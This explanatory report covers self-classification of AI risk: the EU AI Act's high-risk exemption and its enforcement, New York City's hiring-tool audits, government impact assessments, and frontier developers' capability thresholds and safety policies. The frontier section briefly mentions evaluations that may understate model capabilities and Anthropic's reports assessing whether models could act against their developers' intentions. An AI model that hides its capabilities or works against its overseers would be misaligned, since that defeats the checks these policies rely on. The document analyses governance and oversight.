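Under Article 80, an authority can fine a provider that fails to comply by the deadline or that misclassified its system to avoid the high-risk rules. To fine a provider for misclassification, the authority has to show why the provider got the classification wrong. The officer who audited Australian games could rarely establish developers' reasons, even when he asked them. An authority under the Act has better evidence because it can read the provider's written assessment, but a company whose assessment is plausible can say it made an honest mistake.

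The maximum fine for breaching a provider's duties is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so one with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. The 2026 amendments extended this lower maximum to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information carries separate, lower fines.

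National authorities supervise most systems, but the Commission's AI Office has exclusive responsibility for most systems built by the same company or group as their underlying general-purpose model, and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. A national authority therefore supervises the nursing tool if a start-up builds it on another company's model, while the AI Office supervises it if the model's own developer sells it.

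Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order the company to explain its system. It can also appoint outside auditors and recover the cost of its work from companies that broke the rules. A national authority that suspects a problem with one of these systems can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office then has four months to say whether it will act.

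Equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can also obtain the documents they need for their work, but they have to request them through the market surveillance authority. Job applicants may complain to that authority, but an applicant who never hears back from a hospital is unlikely to know that software ranked her, let alone how its maker classified it.

### Providers also check their own compliance

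Once a provider classifies its system as high-risk, the system must undergo a conformity assessment before it is sold, to verify that it meets the Act's requirements. For a recruitment tool, the provider does this assessment too. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems can require an outside body, and even their providers may sometimes do the assessment themselves if they follow recognised technical standards.

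For AI in regulated products, the assessment procedure depends on the product's own safety law. The European Parliament and Council clarified that a high-risk AI component does not by itself require a manufacturer to have an outside body assess the product. If the product's law lets manufacturers who follow recognised standards assess their own products, they can still do so, as long as they also apply standards covering the Act's requirements for AI.

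A provider of a recruitment tool therefore judges first whether the tool is high-risk, and then whether it meets the requirements for high-risk systems. Providers must test these systems against performance measures set in advance and examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination. These duties still apply to a misclassified tool, but a provider that believes its tool is exempt is unlikely to carry them out. It may then never discover that the tool ranks women below equally qualified men.

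### New dates and old systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply to listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. The amendments postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. The Commission had proposed these as the latest dates, with an earlier start if standards and guidance were ready sooner, but the European Parliament and Council made them fixed. They blamed the delay on late standards and guidance, and on countries that had not set up their authorities in time.

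The amendments moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery law, also by 2 August 2028.

Many systems already on sale when the high-risk rules start to apply will be exempt from them. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a system by then, it can keep selling the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years, even if it plainly scores applicants. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

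This gives companies a reason to launch early and to avoid describing later updates as significant. The register will also contain little information about older products, so an authority that used it to estimate how often providers misclassify their systems would see mainly new and substantially redesigned ones.

### The unfinished guidelines

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with a list of practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission moved the deadline for its consultation on the draft from 23 June to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year.

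The guidelines will not be binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still expects national authorities to follow the Commission's approach. Secure Privacy advises any company that departs from the guidelines to keep a well-reasoned record of why it did so.

Guidelines can correct misunderstandings, but companies can also use them to learn how to describe a product so that it avoids the high-risk class. A provider that has read the examples knows that "organising CVs" is exempt and "matching candidates" is not. The Commission has tried to limit this by looking at what a system does and how the provider markets it. An authority will still have to check the provider's description against the product.

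### The dispute over the exemption

The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include the exemption, so every system on the list would have been high-risk. Parliament and the Council added versions of it during the negotiations. In Parliament's 2023 version, a provider that considered its system harmless had to notify an authority, which had three months to object. The final law replaced this early check with the written assessment and the register.

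Supporters of the exemption argue that the list is too broad without it, because a recruitment tool that schedules interviews would face the same duties as one that rejects applicants. In its 2021 impact assessment, before anyone had complied with the law, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification would add €3,000 to €7,500.

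Industry also complained about the rules more generally. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause, arguing that the rules were unclear and overlapping. Their letter is evidence of how large companies saw the burden, but it contains no measure of what the exemption or the register would cost.

In September 2023 more than a hundred civil-society organisations, including European Digital Rights and Access Now, called the exemption a dangerous loophole and asked lawmakers to remove it. They argued that developers would have an incentive to classify their systems as harmless, that authorities would lack the resources to check them, and that responsible companies would be at a disadvantage. These were predictions rather than findings, because nobody had yet used the exemption.

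The Commission's own cost estimate supports part of their case. It implies that a provider that wrongly claims the exemption saves between €9,000 and €14,500 per system. Suppose authorities check one exempted system in 85, the rate at which Australian officials checked questionnaire ratings, and fine every offender €300,000. The expected fine is then about €3,500, which is less than the provider saves. Authorities could change this by targeting their checks well, and a provider also risks having to pay to redesign its product if ordered to comply. But authorities would not fine every offender the maximum, and some providers could persuade them that the mistake was honest.

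The argument resumed when the Commission proposed to abolish the register for exempted systems. The Commission reasoned that registration is a disproportionate burden because these systems pose no significant risk, and that authorities could still request the written assessment. But the Commission assumes that providers have classified their systems correctly, and the register exists partly to help others find systems they have misclassified. An authority also has to know that a system exists before it can request the assessment.

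The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee the EU's privacy rules, opposed the change in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026. They argued that abolishing registration would weaken accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption when they were not entitled to it. They had no error rates to cite either, because the high-risk rules did not yet apply.

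The adopted text keeps the public list of companies that claim the exemption, as critics wanted, and gives industry a shorter form. But Parliament and the Council removed the summary of the provider's reasons, which was the most useful entry for judging whether the exemption works. Article 6 requires the Commission to delete any of the four conditions if "concrete and reliable evidence" shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Authorities cannot tell from the register alone which claims are wrong, so to gather such evidence they will have to request the written assessments and compare them with the systems.

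## What has happened where organisations already classify their own AI systems?

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not apply yet, so nobody knows how often providers will misclassify their systems under them. For now the evidence comes from researchers who have tried out the Act's tiers, employers in New York City, and government agencies that classify their own software. An organisation can fail to classify a system, put it in the wrong tier, or choose the right tier and then neglect the duties that come with it. There is some evidence on missing classifications and neglected duties, but very little on wrong tiers, because an outsider has to examine a system to detect that error.

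### Can people apply the EU's tiers?

In early 2023 the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, but could not decide about the other 40 percent (*AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, 2023). The true share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anything from 18 to 58 percent. The study discusses unclear cases in critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

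The Act was still a draft at the time, and the exemption in Article 6(3) was not yet final. Some of the uncertainty also came from descriptions of the systems that lacked detail, according to the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database*. A provider would have known more about its own product than these descriptions included.

The institute repeated the exercise with the final law in *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026). It collected public descriptions of 2,451 products and uses from 628 German AI startups, and gave each startup the class of its riskiest product or use. It could not classify 69 startups, or 11 percent. One sold software that tracks people's movements in video, and the institute could not tell from the description whether the software could also identify them. Of the other 559 startups, 25.4 percent were high-risk, 26.3 percent had only transparency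 duties, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine, and 48.3 percent were low-risk.

The institute contrasts the 25.4 percent with the European Commission's 2021 estimate that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications would be high-risk. The two figures may be compatible, because the Commission counted applications while the institute counted companies, which had about four products or uses each. If 7 percent of all uses were high-risk and they were spread randomly, about 25 percent of companies with four uses would have at least one high-risk use. The institute also did not apply the Article 6(3) exemption, so some of the startups it counted as high-risk may be exempt.

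Five language models made the initial classifications by majority vote. Two human reviewers then checked each one and discussed any they doubted. The models and the reviewers agreed on 89.6 percent of the startups:

| Reviewers' final class | Models said high-risk | Models said transparency duties | Models said low-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 142 | 0 | 0 |
| Transparency duties | 6 | 140 | 1 |
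| Low-risk | 49 | 2 | 219 |

In 57 of the 58 disagreements, the models had assigned the higher class, and they missed none of the startups that the reviewers considered high-risk. However, the reviewers' judgments were not independent, because they saw the models' answers before giving their own. This probably increased agreement. If a model wrongly classified a product as low-risk and gave a plausible reason, a reviewer may have accepted the classification.

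*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) reports almost the same level of agreement but errors in the opposite direction. Experts and a language model agreed on the risk class of 90 percent of 138 uses of AI. For the other 14, the experts thought they had too little information to decide, but the model classified the uses as low-risk. A company that used such a model to classify its products could get a low-risk rating because it had left something out of the description.

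Some boundaries are also harder to apply than others. The Act explicitly describes prohibited and high-risk uses. However, *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), which offers test cases for AI systems that apply the Act, finds no clear definition separating limited from minimal risk. Choosing between them can depend on the keywords in a description. Confusing these two categories matters less than misjudging whether a system is high-risk.

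Engineers and product managers will often be the ones who have to classify real products. *Self-Service or Not?* tested a web questionnaire on 78 employees of a company with more than 100,000 staff. Researchers watched 11 of them classify AI systems from their own work, and the other 67 used the tool alone.

Some employees in the observed sessions gave wrong answers because they misunderstood the question. For example, several answered the tool's question about prohibited practices by considering how somebody might misuse their system instead of what it was for. Others struggled with "safety component", which the Act and the EU's machinery law defined differently. An engineer who knew the machinery definition could have given the wrong answer without noticing. Half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident using the tool without help.

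Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 reported trouble with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether another EU law requires an outside assessment of the product. For many products, the answer determines whether they are high-risk. The employees opened examples and definitions more than any other help. They rated access to an expert very highly in the survey, but only 9 percent clicked to see an expert's contact details.

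The study gives no error rate, and no study can yet give an authoritative one. The Australian auditors could compare a game's rating with the Classification Board's decision, but no authority has ruled on a system under the Act's high-risk rules. Without such rulings, two experts may agree on a classification and both be wrong. These studies also test only whether people know the right tier, because the researchers and employees had nothing to gain from choosing a low one.

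### Employers in New York City

Employers in New York City have an incentive to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't cover their hiring tools. Under the law, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses an automated hiring tool must have an independent auditor test it for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

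The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, depending on how much influence they say it has. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies and does not have to register or explain that decision.

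*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) looked at what employers did in the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job applicant might. After checking the findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 bias audits and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

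It would be wrong to conclude that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons why the students might have found nothing, which differ widely in what they say about the employer:

| Possible reason | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no automated hiring tool | It has no duty |
| It doesn't know about the law | It never classified its tool |
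| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | It classified the tool, rightly or wrongly |
| It is still looking for an auditor | It accepts the duty but has not met it |
| It has an audit and has chosen not to publish it | It accepts the duty but has not met it |
| It sends the notice directly to applicants | It may be complying out of public view |
| It published the documents where they are hard to find | It has complied, perhaps inadequately |

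Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An outsider can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many of the others are required to, because nobody knows how many use a tool the law covers. The same problem could arise under the EU AI Act when a provider decides that its system falls outside the list of high-risk uses and so does not register it.

Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York, which is a lawful way to avoid the audit. Nobody checked these answers, and employers may have been more willing to reply if they were comfortable with their answer.

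A few public statements suggest that some employers misunderstood the test. Some told applicants that they did not rely solely on automated tools, but that alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers a tool that counts for more than any other factor. Another employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not covered, in which case the law did not require the audit.

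In *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024), the journalist Hilke Schellmann said that many employers were using human involvement as a loophole. The law does contain such a loophole, but we cannot tell from the published documents how many employers have used it.

### Why an employer might keep quiet

Publishing a bad audit result can be expensive for an employer. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is the tool's selection rate for one group divided by its rate for the most-selected group. If a tool selects 30 percent of women and 40 percent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit low ratios, but a federal agency or a rejected applicant could use the audit as evidence against the employer.

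Wright and colleagues found 386 ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study by Groves and colleagues said many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that removed an audit showing ratios below 0.8, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

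If the auditors are right, some employers classified their tools correctly but did not publish what the law requires. Clearer definitions would not change their behaviour. The law's penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. An employer may fear a discrimination case more than the fine, especially if it thinks the city is unlikely to notice a missing audit.

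More audits have appeared since. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 bias audits. This total does not show whether the compliance rate has risen, because the number of covered tools is still unknown.

### How the city enforced the law

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 but did not ask for that role. Its commissioner at the time told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She described an "education-first approach" and said there had not been a significant number of complaints.

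In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. The auditors phoned the city's information line with test complaints, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An operator told one caller to complain to the employer, Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. So the small number of complaints is poor evidence that employers were complying.

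The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data, and how companies published the results. Some companies may have had more than one violation, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law.

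Timko and Schmidt note that all 32 companies had already published bias audits. These companies had accepted that the law covered them, so the 17 potential violations concern how they carried out their duties. Reviewing them could not reveal employers that had wrongly decided they were exempt.

The agency told the Comptroller it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of bias audits. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the agency no power to start an investigation without a complaint. The Comptroller concluded that the agency has this power but rarely used it.

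Enforcement may now become stricter under a new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. An employer that does so will at least have to decide whether each tool is covered.

### Governments that grade their own systems

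A government department faces extra work and delay when its software is placed in a high risk tier, though it doesn't lose customers. It may also prefer to avoid public attention.

Canada turns the department's answers into a score. Before a federal department uses an automated system to make or support an administrative decision, it has to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. This questionnaire covers matters such as the data, the people affected and whether the effects are reversible. The answers earn points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines the tier:

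| Impact score | Level |
|---|---|
| 0–25% | I |
| 26–50% | II |
| 51–75% | III |
| 76–100% | IV |

Other questions cover safeguards, such as consultation and tests for bias. If the department earns at least 80 percent of the points available for safeguards, the system's impact score falls by 15 percent. A system that scores 55 percent starts at level III, where a human has to make the final decision. With enough safeguards, its score falls to about 47 percent, which puts it at level II, where the system may decide alone. A department can therefore avoid the requirement for a human decision by exaggerating its safeguards.

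Departments have to publish their assessments, which makes missing ones easier to look for. In 2024 researchers led by Joanna Redden of Western University counted about 300 automated tools that Canadian federal bodies had used or tried, when only about 20 assessments were public. Many of the tools did not need an assessment, because they made no decisions about people or were older than the rule. As in New York, the number of published assessments does not show how many are missing or whether the published scores are correct. Checking the scores would require someone with access to the system to answer the questions again.

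In the United States, federal agencies publish inventories of their AI uses and mark the riskiest ones. Since April 2025 these have been labelled "high-impact", which means the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The White House lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, but an agency can decide, in writing, that a particular system does not meet the definition. Like a New York employer, an agency can argue that its staff make the decision and the software only helps. High-impact systems need testing, an impact assessment and human oversight. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, stop using the system or grant a waiver.

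The 2024 inventories used an earlier definition. Agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and marked 227 of them, about 13 percent, as affecting rights or safety. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, had found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 earlier inventories. This is evidence of poor record-keeping, but it doesn't establish how many of the unmarked uses belonged in the higher tier, or whether agencies applied the safeguards to the uses they marked.

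New York City also relies on its agencies to report the AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The city says its March report documented a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting, more tools or both.

The Australian National Audit Office examined one agency, the Australian Taxation Office, which had 43 of its own AI models in use in May 2024. The tax office's rules required a data ethics assessment, but by August 2024 it had not completed one for 74 percent of its models (about 32). It also lacked a central view of where it was using AI.

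The tax office deployed 14 of the models between July 2023 and May 2024, and the auditors found no evidence that it was monitoring their performance on an ongoing basis. The auditors did not report that the tax office had understated the risk of any model. A missing ethics assessment is a more basic failure than a wrong risk tier, because it leaves no judgement for an auditor to correct. The tax office had no sales to protect, so commercial pressure cannot explain the gaps. It agreed to complete the missing assessments and planned to have a monitoring system in place by December 2026.

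### Asking the state to confirm the tier

South Korea and Vietnam have passed laws under which companies classify their own AI systems but can ask the government for help. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, a company has to work out in advance whether its product is "high-impact" AI, a category that includes certain uses in healthcare, hiring, lending and energy supply. A company that is unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the classification.

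Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, requires providers to classify their systems as high, medium or low risk before release. A provider that chooses high or medium must keep a file supporting its choice and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology. A provider that cannot determine the tier can send the ministry its technical documents and ask for guidance. Low-risk systems have fewer formalities, so the systems most likely to be under-classified are also the least documented.

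Both laws are less than a year old, and there are no error rates for either. There is also no evidence yet on how many companies have failed to classify their systems or ignored the duties of their tier. South Korea has promised companies a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines, so early results may be a poor guide to how companies will behave once fines begin.

The option to ask should help honest companies that find the rules confusing, as the engineers who struggled with the term "safety component" did. It is less likely to attract a company that suspects the answer will cost it money. Even developers with little to lose may not ask. In the Australian games trial, they rarely requested the free rating checks.

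## What must frontier developers report about their own models, and who sets the tier?

A South Korean company that is unsure of its AI system's tier can ask a ministry to confirm it, but a frontier developer has no ministry to ask when it is unsure whether its model could help somebody build a biological weapon. Developers wrote the capability thresholds, and their own executives decide when a model has reached one. Lawmakers have begun to require reports on these decisions but mostly leave the decisions to the companies.

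### From a danger to a tier

A developer first names a danger, usually biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, or AI that speeds up AI research. It then sets a threshold, which is an ability that would make the danger serious. In its safety policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Claude's developer Anthropic sets one threshold at the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

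Next, the developer tests the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, some with the model's help and some without. If 10 percent succeed without the model and 25 percent succeed with it, the model has made success 2.5 times as likely. Somebody at the company must still judge whether that counts as significant help and how closely the simulation resembles a real attack.

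A model may score low only because the testers did not bring out its full capabilities. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had not used basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company believed it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated its models.

### Who decides at three companies

The three best-known policies all leave the final decision inside the company:

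| | OpenAI (April 2025 version) | Anthropic (July 2026 version) | Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Staff, whose findings go to an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with feedback from other staff | Staff, using "early warning" tests |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's own governance bodies |
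| Who oversees the decision | A committee of the board | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Google's own governance bodies |
| If tests can't rule an ability out | The advisory group can call for deeper tests or recommend safeguards | The company has to explain the remaining risk in a published report | An alert threshold, set below the real one, prompts a response plan |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is an employee responsible for carrying out and interpreting the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body that can appoint members of Anthropic's board. Under the current policy, Anthropic tells the board and the trust about a decision after the two executives have made it. The board and the trust must approve the decision only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk competitors' models already pose.

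Google DeepMind's alert threshold works like a safety margin. If a model passes the easier test, the company starts to prepare before the model reaches the level the company considers dangerous. Google DeepMind also chooses the size of the margin.

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all took precautions when their tests were inconclusive. Anthropic did so first, in May. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" for biological and chemical risk, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model reached an alert threshold for weapons risks.

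### The decision on Claude Opus 4

At the time, Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was the ordinary level. ASL-3 added stronger protection against theft of the model and filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model in either of two situations:

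- The model's abilities were far enough below the thresholds for ASL-2 to be appropriate.
- The model had passed a threshold, and Anthropic had put ASL-3 in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger.

The system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who could also use Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic did not conclude that the model had passed the threshold requiring ASL-3 safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. It therefore released the model with those safeguards on 22 May 2025.

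This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty. If Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, Anthropic paid for security it didn't need and its filters blocked some legitimate questions about biology. If the model was above the threshold and Anthropic had chosen ASL-2, millions of people would have had access to a model that could help with a biological weapon. The policy also rightly put the burden of proof on Anthropic, which had to show that a model was far from the threshold before using the weaker safeguards.

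Anthropic could take the precaution because the ASL-3 safeguards were ready. It had also relaxed them slightly eight days before the release. Its earlier rules already excused it from protecting the model against the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. According to the changelog in its current policy, the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all those compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the filters, so the few employees able to steal the model hardly affected the risk. The argument is reasonable, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to meet it, which a game developer can't do with a ratings board's definitions.

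### What replaced the safety levels

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, saying the rewrite was meant to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026). Under the old policy, it had promised safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptable regardless of what competitors did. It now argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

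Anthropic's current policy still has thresholds, but crossing one no longer triggers a fixed list of safeguards. For each threshold, Anthropic lists what it plans to do itself and, separately, its recommendations for the whole industry, but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still uses the term ASL-3 for safeguards it already has, and promises to maintain or improve them for models that could help novices with weapons. For future dangers, it considers a preset list of controls too rigid and wants developers to make a strong argument for safety instead.

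Anthropic has to publish those arguments in Risk Reports every three to six months. The August 2026 *Risk Report* makes eight claims about why Anthropic's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions, and includes Claude's review of that assessment. This gives outsiders much more reasoning to examine than a single label such as "ASL-3" would. But the research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI thought it better on balance for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow, though it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

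### A threshold that kept moving

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much classification still depends on judgement. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, automated research is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

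"Double" means two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Progress has doubled if a single year brings the gain of two normal years, which is 81-fold (9 × 9). To apply this rule, the company has to estimate how fast AI would have advanced without AI's help, which nobody can observe.

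In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold as it then stood. It admitted that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, so that its safeguards would not depend solely on its judgement about the threshold.

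Anthropic then revised the threshold in April and again in July. The July revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI makes research much faster but other sources of progress slow down by as much, because the overall trend might then continue instead of accelerating.

On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had reported in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns one model and the filing concerns the company's direction. According to METR's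 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), models from mid-July had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

Under the policy, declaring the threshold met triggers measures that include plans for much stronger security and detailed logs of AI development. Anthropic must also get outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model it believes has crossed this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The company's own judgement therefore helps determine whether it must let others check its work. It is unclear whether the November decision triggers this duty. The decision rested on expected future models, but Zinner reports that the same filing dropped an earlier statement that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

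This declaration was at least in the stricter direction, but a company selling shares may have mixed motives for making it. Investors could see a warning that AI is speeding up the company's research as a reason to buy, and American securities law punishes companies that leave important risks out of a prospectus.

### What the laws require

The EU AI Act has a tier for the most capable models, those that could cause serious harm across the Union, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which are single calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

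The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting this condition or learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite the computing power. The Commission decides whether the argument is good enough. This is stricter than the exemption for high-risk systems, where the provider's own conclusion stands until an authority challenges it. The Commission can also put a smaller model in the tier on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists.

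Providers of models in the systemic-risk tier must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. Most large developers have signed the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, a signatory defines its own risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. It then sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable. The Commission decides whether a model poses systemic risk, while the developer sets the finer tiers within that category and justifies them to the AI Office.

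California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. With each new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law has no procedure for contesting a tier.

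New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

| | Who sets the tier | What the developer reports | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider notifies, and the Commission can overrule it | Notification, technical documentation, serious incidents | Fines for misleading answers to the Commission's requests |
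| Code of Practice | The developer defines finer tiers | Safety framework and Model Reports, sent to the AI Office | No penalties of its own |
| SB 53 | The developer, under its own framework | Public framework, a report with each new frontier model, incidents | Up to $1 million per violation for large developers |
| RAISE Act | The developer, under its own framework | Much the same as SB 53 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

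California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A developer that hides a bad test result could break the law, while one that tested carefully and still missed a dangerous ability would not. The ban therefore discourages deliberate misclassification but does little about mistakes developers make because they don't know what a model can do.

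SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its published framework, which turns some of the company's promises into legal duties. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its more ambitious promises out of the framework. Anthropic, for example, calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and addresses California's requirements in separate, less well-known documents. Violating the policy therefore doesn't automatically violate the framework that California enforces.

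### Counting the operations

Lawmakers chose computing power because it can be calculated before anyone has tested the model. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or part of one) of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁵. That is just over the EU's threshold and far below California's.

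The developer knows both figures, but most large developers publish neither. A cloud company that rents out the chips knows how long they ran but not necessarily what they were doing. Outsiders usually have to guess from prices and speeds, and small changes in their assumptions matter. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum thread, Vladimir Nesov says he previously estimated that training Anthropic's Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. He now guesses that they have 450 billion active parameters instead of 650 billion and used half as many tokens per parameter, which works out at about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. The first estimate is three times California's limit, and the second is below it.

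Nesov changed his mind because of a disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

Whether these models fall outside the Californian law depends on which computation Anthropic counted. SB 53 counts the computation used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes. The EU also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not mention. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10²⁵ operations on the original run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning and 1 × 10²⁵ on generating data. The total is 10.5 × 10²⁵,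 just above California's limit, but it drops to 9.5 × 10²⁵, just below the limit, if data generation is excluded.

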